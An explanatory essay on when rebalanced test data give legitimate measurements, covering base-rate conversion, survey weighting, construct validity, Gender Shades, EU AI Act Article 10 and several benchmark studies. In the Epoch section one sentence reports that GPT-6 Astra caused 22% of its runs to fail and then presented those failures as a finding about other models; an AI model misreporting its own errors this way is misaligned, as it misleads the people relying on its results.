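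In experiments that Gendler describes, most participants accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with race. She counts their refusal to consider the figures as a loss of information, but she also thinks it may be fair to spread the cost, since the correlation presumably results from white privilege. An insurer could leave the data unchanged, study the accurate figures, and then decide not to set prices by them.

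### Moving the data towards a better world

Some people want data to show a fairer world even if the existing data are accurate. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) explain why this can go wrong. In political philosophy, *ideal theory* describes a just world and then measures how far the real one falls short. Fazelpour and Lipton think most research on fair algorithms does this on a small scale, by choosing some form of equality between groups and adjusting a model to bring it closer to that equality.

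A gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. In US higher education, East Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are underrepresented because of such a history. Both cases violate demographic parity, but they call for different responses. A perfectly just society might take no notice of race, but ending affirmative action now wouldn't necessarily bring such a society closer.

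Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with real applications to a graduate programme in computer science. An algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender directly, so it favoured applicants who resembled women on paper, such as those in human-computer interaction, a field that more women had chosen. This equalised the overall rates but penalised applicants in male-dominated fields like machine learning, including the women.

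Rebalancing text could have a similar effect. Suppose 70 of 100 sentences about doctors describe men and 30 describe women, and a developer adds 40 about women to even them out. If most of the new sentences are about paediatricians, nearly all the surgeons will still be men. A model trained on the text might then associate women with paediatrics more strongly than before.

This doesn't justify leaving the data alone, because releasing a model trained on existing proportions also affects people. Fazelpour and Lipton recommend starting with a specific injustice, then finding out what causes it and who is responsible for changing it. They treat an ideal as a hypothesis about what might help, to be revised if it doesn't. For instance, if an employer's software ranks women too low, the cause might be a shortage of women in the training data, which the developer could fix. Or managers might have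 been giving women worse performance ratings for the same work. In that case, adding records of more women with the same unfair ratings would not help, and the employer would have to change how it measures performance.

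## When a rebalanced test is a legitimate measurement

If an employer suspects that its hiring software ranks women too low, the right mix of test cases depends on what the employer wants to find out. To learn how many mistakes the software will make over the next year, it should use applications in the proportions it receives them. To learn how well the software works for women, it needs plenty of women's applications, even if few women apply. To learn whether the software reacts to gender itself, it can submit each application twice, under a man's name and a woman's, and count how often the ranking changes.

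The paired test ranks each application twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. No employer will ever see such a mix of applicants, but the test is still valid because the two versions differ only in the name, so the name must cause any change in rank. Real applications can't show this as clearly, because the men and women who apply may also differ in training or experience. But the paired test doesn't measure how many women lose a job this way. If the ranking changes for 12 of 200 pairs and all 12 are borderline applications, that number depends on how many real applicants are borderline.

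### A small group in a large population

Suppose 90% of a system's users belong to group one and 10% to group two. The system is right 95% of the time for group one and 70% for group two, so its accuracy across all users is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%, or 92.5%.

A tester who doesn't know these figures can afford to check 1,000 cases. A random sample will contain about 100 from group two. The *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

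√(p(1 − p)/n)

for a group with accuracy p and n cases. For group two it is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points, so the tester could easily measure anything from 61% to 79%. With 500 cases from each group, the standard error falls to 2.0 points and the range narrows to between 66% and 74%.

| What the tester estimates | Random 1,000 (standard error) | 500 from each group (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
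| Accuracy for group one | 95% (0.7) | 95% (1.0) |
| Accuracy for group two | 70% (4.6) | 70% (2.0) |
| Raw average | 92.5% (0.8) | 82.5% (1.1) |
| Average weighted to the population | 92.5% (0.8) | 92.5% (0.9) |

The raw average of the balanced test is 10 points too low, because it describes a population in which half the users belong to group two. To correct it, the tester counts each case from group one 1.8 times (0.9/0.5) and each case from group two 0.2 times (0.1/0.5). In this example, the corrected average is almost as precise as the one from the random sample, and the tester learns much more about group two.

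The choice of average can also change which system scores higher. Suppose a rival is right 93% of the time for group one and 80% for group two. It wins on the raw balanced average, 86.5% to 82.5%, but loses on the population average, 91.7% to 92.5%. Someone might reasonably prefer the rival because it is much better for the users who get the worst service. But that is a judgement about how much each group should count, and people who publish only the balanced average make that judgement for their readers.

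### How often a flag is right

The error is much larger when a tester balances the labels and then reports how often the system's flags are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 450 hateful posts and 25 harmless ones, so 94.7% of the posts it flags are hateful.

On a site where 1% of posts are hateful, 10,000 posts include 100 hateful ones, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless posts. Only 90 of the 585 flagged posts, or 15.4%, are hateful. A moderator who trusted the balanced test and deleted every flagged post would be wrong more than five times out of six.

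The detection rate of 90% and the false-alarm rate of 5% are the same in both settings, because each comes from a single class of posts. The share of flags that are right, which researchers call *precision*, depends on both classes and on the base rate b:

precision = (b × detection rate) / (b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate).

The tester can get the same answer by reweighting the balanced test. Hateful posts are 1% of the site and 50% of the test, so each gets a weight of 0.02 (0.01/0.5), and each harmless post gets a weight of 1.98 (0.99/0.5). The 450 correct flags then add up to 9 and the 25 false ones to 49.5, so the share of flags that are correct is 9/58.5, again 15.4%.

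Accuracy at natural proportions can mislead too. A filter that never flags anything classifies 99% of the posts on this site correctly, while the detector classifies 95% correctly. On the balanced test, the useless filter scores 50% and the detector 92.5%. A random sample of 1,000 posts would also contain only about ten hateful ones, so the estimated detection rate would have a standard error of 9.5 percentage points.

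An even split isn't ideal either. With 500 harmless posts, the tester could easily measure a false-alarm rate anywhere from 3.1% to 6.9%, so the converted precision could be anywhere from 12% to 23%. With 5,000 harmless posts, the precision would range from about 14% to 17%. Harmless posts are easy to find, so a tester who wants to know the precision should collect many more of them than of hateful ones.

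### The general rule

Survey statisticians worked out how to handle such samples decades ago. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, presented a general technique for samples in which cases have unequal chances of selection. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* explains the rule, which is to weight each case by one over its probability of selection. The estimate of a population total is

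Σ yₖ/πₖ,

where the sum runs over the cases in the sample, yₖ is the quantity to add up and πₖ is the probability of selecting case k.

If the site has a million posts and 10,000 of them are hateful, a tester who picks 500 hateful posts at random gives each a 0.05 probability of being chosen, so each one stands for 20 posts. Each of the 500 harmless posts stands for 1,980. With yₖ equal to 1 for a flagged post and 0 for any other, the estimate is 450 × 20 = 9,000 correct flags and 25 × 1,980 = 49,500 false ones, so 15.4% of flags are correct, as before. The weights of 0.02 and 1.98 are 20 and 1,980 divided by 1,000.

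The rule works because the two effects of the selection probability cancel. A case with a probability of 0.05 enters the sample one time in 20, and counts 20 times when it does, so its average contribution over all possible samples is yₖ. The estimate is therefore right on average for any proportions the tester chooses, as long as every case in the population had some chance of selection and the tester knows that chance.

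### When no weights will help

These requirements are harder to meet than the example suggests. To pick 500 hateful posts at random, a tester would have to know which of the million posts are hateful. Testers are more likely to take a shortcut, such as searching for slurs. Suppose 60% of hateful posts contain a slur on the tester's list, and the detector catches 98% of these and 78% of the others, which averages 90%. A test built by searching for the slurs will give a detection rate of 98%. Weighting can't correct this error, because hateful posts without a listed slur had no chance of being selected.

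The tester could avoid this by also sampling some posts without a listed slur and weighting the two sets separately. That would mean labeling many posts to find a few hateful ones, because only about four in every thousand posts without a listed slur would be hateful. If the tester instead uses posts that readers have reported, most hateful posts have some chance of being selected, but that chance is unknown. The tester can estimate it, but errors in the estimate will affect the result.

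Conversion also fails when a test maker picks unusual cases within a class. For example, the harmless half of a test might consist of posts that quote slurs in order to condemn them. If the detector wrongly flags 30% of these, converting the result to a base rate of 1% gives a precision of 2.9%, far below the true 15.4%. The weights correct the proportions of hateful and harmless posts, but the harmless posts are still unusual. The test is still a good check of whether the detector can tell abuse from a discussion of abuse.

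Adversarial filtering causes the same problem on a larger scale. A model's score on the filtered WinoGrande, for instance, does not estimate its score on the original questions.

Even if each class is sampled perfectly, estimating the detector's precision on the live site from a rebalanced test requires the base rate, and base rates change. If 2% of the site's posts were hateful, the detector's precision would be 27%. An alternative is to run the detector on live posts and have people label a random sample of those it flags. This measures precision directly, but not how much abuse the detector misses. Researchers who compared rebalanced tests with natural data have found inflated scores on the rebalanced tests.

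### Whether the test captures the concept

A test can have the right proportions and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a *construct*, such as a patient's need for care, from its *operationalisation*, which is whatever people measure in its place. Friedler and colleagues similarly separate real qualities from measurements. *Construct validity* is how well the measurements capture the construct.

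A clear example is software that selected patients for extra medical care in the United States. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. Someone who tested the model on a perfectly random sample of patients, with costs as the correct answers, might have found nothing wrong.

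In the hate-speech test, people label the posts, and their labels count as the correct answers. If they label every use of a slur as hateful, including friendly uses within the group it refers to, a detector that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct on those posts, whether the test is balanced or natural.

Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to look for such faults. A measurement should agree with other good measurements of the same construct and shouldn't follow something unrelated. But agreement can be misleading. For example, risk scores based on arrests will tend to agree with other scores based on arrests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both checks to benchmarks. If several tests of mathematical reasoning measure the same ability, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, and the pattern should also distinguish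 that ability from others.

Measurements should also be stable. A model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe the teaching changed that much. A detection rate based on ten hateful posts is also likely to change a lot from one test to the next.

Some constructs have more than one reasonable definition, and hatefulness is surely one of them. Jacobs and Wallach think such constructs can still be measured, but they want people to state which definition they are using. They also treat validity as a matter of degree, so a test maker can't establish it once and for all.

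Rebalancing can make a test more valid, for instance when a test of whether a model understands "not" includes many sentences that break the usual pattern. The test maker still has to decide what counts as a correct answer. With stereotypes, that can mean choosing whether to ask how the world is or how it should be.

### Five conditions

A rebalanced test is a legitimate measurement if its makers meet the following conditions.

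1. They name the target, meaning the population, the period and the quantity they want to estimate.
2. They know how each case got into the test, and with what probability if they want to generalise to the population.
3. They report results for each group or class, since readers can combine separate figures with any weights they like but can't take an average apart.
4. They convert the results to the base rates of a real setting before claiming anything about performance there.
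5. They give reasons to think that the cases and the correct answers capture the concept.

A narrower claim requires less evidence. For example, an employer doesn't need a base rate to claim only that its software ranks the same application differently under two names. Tests on natural data have to meet the same conditions as rebalanced tests. A random sample from one site meets the condition about selection only for that site, and the tester still has to defend the labels.

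### Gender Shades

The standard example of a balanced test is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which audited programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. It first examined two existing benchmarks and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Of the 500 people in IJB-A, 22 (4.4%) were women with darker skin. If a program misclassified a third of these women, the standard error of that error rate would be 10 percentage points.

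Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and the three lightest types counted as lighter. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the new test, or about 270 people, which cuts the standard error to about 3 points.

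| Error rate | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

One minus each of these figures is the share of a group that a program classified correctly, which is the only reading that makes the numbers add up. The paper calls this share "positive predictive value", which is normally another name for precision. The difference matters because a group's error rate, unlike precision, doesn't depend on how many people from other groups are in the test.

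The overall error rates do depend on the mix of people in the test. If each group's error rate stayed the same, a test with IJB-A's mix would give overall error rates of 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. Face++ and IBM would look fairly reliable even though they misclassified over a third of darker-skinned women. Neither these figures nor those in the table are the error rates customers would see, which would depend on whose photographs they submit.

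Differences in image quality are unlikely to explain why Microsoft's program misclassified more darker-skinned women than darker-skinned men. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and more consistent poses than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were of good and even quality. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and nobody else. The subset included about 190 darker-skinned men but only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors for lighter-skinned women is weak evidence that the program is accurate for them.

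The audit doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that skin colour may correlate with facial shapes, or with ways of displaying gender, that were rare in the companies' training data. A tester would need pairs of images that differed only in skin tone to separate its effect from the others.

Members of parliament aren't a random sample of any larger population, so 34.7% isn't an estimate of IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women in general. Buolamwini and Gebru expect error rates to be higher on everyday photographs, because the people in official portraits face the camera in decent light. That makes the audit good evidence for its main claim, that a respectable overall score can conceal very poor results for one group. It is weaker evidence about using face recognition to identify suspects, a different task that they say needs separate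 tests.

The test's weakest part is its concept of gender, partly because the companies' programs offered only two labels and the documentation didn't explain whether these referred to biological sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned the correct labels based on names, titles and appearance, so the test measures how often a program agrees with people's perception of someone's gender. They acknowledge that this leaves out transgender identities. All the figures describe the programs as they were in April and May 2017.

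### What "representative" means

The parliamentary test is representative in some senses of the word and unrepresentative in others. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's history and find no single meaning.

In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed at an international statistics congress that a sample could serve as a miniature of a whole population. Many people still use "representative" in this sense. But no sample can match a population in every respect, so someone has to choose which characteristics matter. Others use "representative" to mean typical. The sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd picked Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 study *Middletown* as a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They admitted that Muncie's small Black and immigrant population was unusual for an industrial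 city, and then left Black residents out of their results.

A third meaning of "representative" is coverage. Chasalow and Levy cite Buolamwini and Raji, who call a dataset "user-representative" if it has equal numbers from each subgroup of a system's users. A miniature would keep the subgroups' actual proportions, so the two differ unless the subgroups are the same size.

In 1934 another statistician, Jerzy Neyman, used "representative" to describe the sampling method rather than the sample. In his sense, a sample can be as unbalanced as its makers like, as long as they know the probabilities of selection and use them in the estimate. In the example with two groups of users, the random sample of 1,000 is a miniature. The 500/500 sample has coverage and, with its weights, also comes from a representative method. Neyman's meaning is the most useful for tests because the same test can be used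 to estimate both the results for each group and the population average.

All of these are harder to judge when conditions change over time. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and cited death rates from sources such as the 1870 census. Activists replied that those figures no longer predicted future death rates because slavery had ended. They also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the death rates were. The first argument is descriptive, so better data could settle it, but the second is normative.

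Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can rarely stand alone. Anyone who uses it should add of whom, in what respect and when.

### How benchmark makers choose their questions

Most language-model benchmarks don't use random sampling. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data, and a further 27.0% did so in part, although a later passage in the paper gives 27.0% as the total. The makers of 55.2% deliberately chose at least some questions to cover a defined range of tasks.

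Convenient questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use to test models, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score won't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

They recommend random or *stratified* sampling, in which the tester divides the population into groups and samples each at a chosen rate. The 500/500 test is a stratified sample, so their call for representative datasets allows rebalancing, but only if there is a record of how the questions were selected.

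The advice is hard to follow for the abilities that benchmarks most often claim to measure, such as reasoning, the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks in the review. Nobody has a list of all reasoning problems, so no question has a probability of selection, and it makes no sense to ask whether the mix is natural until someone names a use, such as answering the questions that a bank's customers send to its chatbot. Without a named use, a score can help compare models on the benchmark's own questions, but there is no natural mix to adjust it to.

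Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance. Some evidence of construct validity was given for 53.4%. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. There is little sign of quick improvement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper about tests of AI agents, still finds that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

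### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the data behind high-risk systems, uses the word "representative". According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. The page also lists biometric categorisation, which might well cover programs like those in *Gender Shades*.

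The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", all "in view of the intended purpose". The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system is intended to be used, and take account of the place and setting of that use. The Commission's summary omits "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule sound stricter than it is, but the summary has no legal force.

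Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative", but it doesn't define the term or mention equal numbers or natural proportions. It allows several datasets to meet the standard in combination, so a provider could presumably use a random sample of applicants to estimate average performance and a balanced one to compare groups. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". That comes close to requiring them to state their target and defend the concept they are measuring. But the article doesn't require them to publish results for each group or convert scores to a real base rate.

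The same standard applies to training data but fits it less well. If most applicants for a job are men, a developer might train software on equal numbers of men and women so that it works for both. This dataset doesn't represent the applicants in Kiaer's sense. The developer would probably have to argue that it is representative enough for the purpose.

None of this is in force yet. The requirements for uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU's Council gave that law final approval in June 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products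 that already have their own safety rules.

The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, which a provider may need in order to compare groups. A new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, replaces a paragraph of Article 10. It lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. Providers and users of other AI systems may do the same under similar conditions, though the article doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

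Providers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first. This protects the people in the dataset, but a provider that deletes the group labels after fixing one version of a system may have to collect them again to check the next version for the same fault.

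## How scores change between rebalanced and natural test data

A tester who knows the real base rate can adjust the results of a rebalanced test to match it, but this doesn't correct for test cases that are unusual for their class. Comparisons of rebalanced and natural tests in medicine, computer security and content moderation give some idea of how much the changed base rate and the unusual cases each inflate scores.

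### Obvious patients and healthy volunteers

Researchers commonly evaluate a new test for a disease in one of two ways. They can try it on people they already know to be ill and a separate group of healthy volunteers, or they can try it on everyone who comes to a clinic with suspicious symptoms and find out afterwards who had the disease. The first way is quicker and lets researchers choose the share of sick people, such as 50%. But it tends to leave out mild and early cases, which a test is more likely to miss, and people with other illnesses that a test could mistake for the disease.

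Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated how much such choices matter. They reviewed 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests, using a measure called the diagnostic odds ratio:

[sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The diagnostic odds ratio multiplies the odds of a correct result in the first group by the odds in the second. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the ratio is 4 × 4, or 16. The ratio was 3.0 times as high in studies with separate groups of patients and controls as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

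The odds ratio doesn't depend on the share of people in a study who are sick, so the changed base rate can't explain this difference. The likely cause is easier cases. If a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 80% among real patients, tripling the odds ratio to 48 would make both look like 87%. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, the two errors combine as follows.

| Setting | Positive results that are correct |
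|---|---|
| Study with equal numbers of obvious cases and healthy volunteers | 87% |
| The same study, converted to a base rate of 10% | 43% |
| The clinic's real patients | 31% |

Converting the base rate removes more than three quarters of the error in this example. The researchers can't remove the rest because their data includes none of the patients who are hard to diagnose.

The way a study establishes the correct diagnosis can also inflate its results. Lijmer and colleagues found odds ratios 1.3 times as high when whoever made the final diagnosis already knew the test result, though the confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 1.9. Ratios were 1.4 times as high in studies that didn't describe the people tested. All these figures come from comparing published studies, which may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

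### Malicious apps

Many programs for recognising malicious Android apps have had impressive published results, with F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score combines precision with the detection rate, which researchers also call recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked in *TESSERACT* whether this meant the problem was solved. They concluded that researchers had commonly inflated their results in two ways, one of which was using an unrealistic mix of apps, which they call *spatial bias*. F1 includes precision, so it depends on how much of the test set is malware, as three invented detectors show.

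| Detector | F1, 50% malware | F1, 10% malware | F1, 1% malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Catches 82%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The second and third detectors have the same score on the evenly split test, but the third is far better where malware is rare. Readers can work this out from the two underlying rates but not from the F1 score alone, so a researcher who publishes only the F1 score leaves them unable to correct the error.

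The other fault was *temporal bias*. If researchers shuffle several years of apps and split them at random, a detector may train on apps from 2016 and then be tested on apps from 2014. In real use, it would have to recognise malware that didn't exist when it was trained. A related mistake is to take the harmless apps from one period and the malicious ones from another. The detector can then score well by recognising an app's age, for instance from functions that only newer versions of Android offer. Reweighting the two classes doesn't fix either mistake.

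Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed rules for realistic experiments and used them to test three detectors from earlier research on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. The results confirmed that the published scores were biased. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even when developers keep retraining them. So a test with realistic proportions also goes out of date, particularly when malware writers are trying to evade the detectors.

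### Abusive posts

Most posts in a random sample are harmless, so many researchers have looked for abuse by searching for topics or words that attract it. This biases the datasets they build. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined popular datasets and found that classifiers scored much lower in realistic settings where this bias was weaker.

The clearest example is a widely used collection of racist and sexist tweets. Its makers searched for subjects that draw such remarks, and some of the tweets they found complained about female sports commentators, so words like "football" and "commentator" became associated with abuse in the data. Wiegand and colleagues also found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A random split puts tweets from these accounts in both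 the training and the test data, so a classifier can score well by recognising a few writers' habits.

They found that such problems were worse in datasets with a lot of implicit abuse, meaning insults that contain no obviously offensive words. A slur is a fairly good sign of abuse on any topic, but without one, a classifier may rely more on the topic.

Adjusting the base rate would correctly lower the precision that researchers report for these datasets, but it wouldn't add racist tweets by other people. The detection rate would still describe how well a classifier recognises one person's racism, which isn't enough to calculate how well it would recognise everyone else's. The datasets also come from different websites and use different definitions of abuse, so sampling may not explain the whole difference in scores. Taking both kinds of sample from a single source would be a better experiment.

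For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau and colleagues started instead from natural data, a collection of all the tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022 (about 375 million, by 40 million users). They dropped retweets and drew a random sample of 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. They drew four more samples of the same size, one each from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, to compare countries where people tweet mainly in English. Annotators labelled all 240,000 tweets.

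Public hate-speech detectors did far worse on these tweets than on the usual academic datasets, especially in non-European languages. Hateful posts are rare on an ordinary day, and this low base rate explains part of any such drop in precision. Tonneau and colleagues also identified two causes related to the content of the posts. Detectors had trouble telling hate speech from merely offensive posts, which raises the false-alarm rate. The groups that academic datasets concentrate on also weren't the ones that people on Twitter attacked most often, which can lower the detection rate.

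A researcher could separate these effects by recalculating a detector's academic results at Twitter's base rate. Any remaining gap would come from differences in the posts or the labelling rules. Anyone choosing a detector needs to know which effect is larger. If the base rate causes most of the drop in scores, a site can raise the threshold for flagging a post or have people review the flagged posts. But if the detector has never learned to recognise attacks on a particular group, a higher threshold will only make it miss more of them.

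Even 20,000 tweets may contain few hateful ones. If there were only 40, the standard error of a 50% detection rate would be 7.9 percentage points. The collection also covers only one day, when Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation for the war in Ukraine, a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter and changed its moderation. It counts each original tweet once, however many people read it, so it measures what people write rather than what they see.

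### Political bias in ChatGPT

Chatbot tests rarely include results from natural data, but OpenAI has published results on political bias from both test prompts and real use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 staff-written prompts, some neutral and some emotionally charged, across 100 topics. It scored the answers for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side of an issue. The models were nearly objective on the neutral prompts and moderately biased on the charged ones, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real use and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias.

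Moderate bias on one test is consistent with almost none on the other. The designed prompts are useful for learning what provokes bias and whether a new model is an improvement, because every model gets the same difficult questions. Only the estimate from real use can show how often users receive a biased answer, since hardly anyone's conversations look like a list of 500 political questions. That estimate is reliable only if the scoring is sound.

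But the 0.01% is a share of all responses, including help with recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that up to 1% of the political ones were biased. And 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000. Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone worried about the total effect on public opinion might want the number of biased answers, while a voter who plans to ask ChatGPT about a tax proposal needs the rate for similar questions.

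Testing on real traffic also doesn't fix a faulty definition of political bias. OpenAI used its own definition in both tests, so both results would miss any kind of bias that its scoring overlooks. False alarms by the scorer can't be common, because they alone would have pushed the estimated rate above 0.01%. Missed cases are a greater worry, because they would make the rate look lower than it is.

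### Easy questions that a model got wrong

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, selected questions in a way that makes the results very unlike those from ordinary use. They wrote new questions to test how reliably leading models handle tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They gave each question four times to five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The question also had to be simple and relatable, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model, a criterion they call "shock value". The test has 544 questions in families of four close variants, with each family built from a question that passed these filters.

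The rule about wrong answers favours hard questions, but they don't have to be very hard. If errors are independent, a question that every model gets right 99% of the time has an 18% chance of producing at least one error in 20 answers. If they get it right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 2%. The test therefore contains far more questions of the first kind than a random set of easy questions would.

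Even so, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Some decline is inevitable with a stricter standard, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right and a 61% chance of getting 16.

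This is good evidence that models can answer a simple question correctly and then fail on the same question or a near copy of it. Researchers can also use the test to compare models, although those used to select the questions may be at a slight disadvantage, since some questions were included because those models got them wrong. The test can't measure how often someone who asks an easy question will get a wrong answer because, as with reasoning benchmarks, Kelly and colleagues had no full list of such questions to sample from. Similarly, their finding that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception depends partly on how many visual questions the test contains.

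### Ecological validity

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning argued for more natural tests in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020). A test has *ecological validity* if its results carry over to the setting where people will use the system. They were writing about systems that people control with ordinary language, such as a music player or a household robot, and complained that researchers had favored large datasets over natural and relevant ones. Some benchmarks used computer-generated text. Others set tasks that nobody needs done, gave workers scripts that influenced their wording, or allowed only one question where a real user would have a conversation.

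They also criticised researchers for not working with the people who would use the system. For example, a system that answers questions about photographs could help blind people, but sighted workers wrote the questions in VQA while looking at the pictures. Blind people who photograph something to find out what it is often take blurred pictures or miss the object. Balancing the answers in VQA does not address this, so a model could do well on the balanced version and still be of little help to someone who needs to know whether a tin contains soup or dog food.

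Tests of whether AI can do office work raise the same concern today. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three recent ones in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that a model could do a whole job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares relying on such benchmarks to searching under a streetlight, and criticises even GDPval, for which hundreds of experts prepared realistic tasks.

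Epoch AI, a research group, has since tested models on its own work. In the first round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models got 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much information as a new employee, and got one attempt without help. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements for human work on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of its runs to produce no answer, and then reported those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

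In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models still didn't meet the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra was 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

These tasks are natural in that people at Epoch do them, but they aren't a random sample even of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough. If the other 11 tasks averaged 65% and this one had scored 100%, including it would have raised the average only to 68%. The removal affects the headline more, because if every task is removed once a model masters it, the results will always suggest that models can't fully do any of the tasks. With 11 tasks, the average is also imprecise. If a model's scores varied between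 tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 6 points.

The results support the conclusion that these models couldn't do this selection of Epoch's work unsupervised. They provide little evidence about how the models would perform in an accountant's office, and they don't measure how much a model helps an employee who checks its drafts and asks for changes, as many users do.

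### What real use leaves out

Even if a developer has access to all of a chatbot's conversations, a random sample of them will contain very few of the worst failures. Suppose one response in a million encourages a suicidal user to act. A sample of 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of including one, and the developer would need about three million for a 95% chance. If the chatbot gives a billion responses a day, the same failure would happen around 1,000 times daily.

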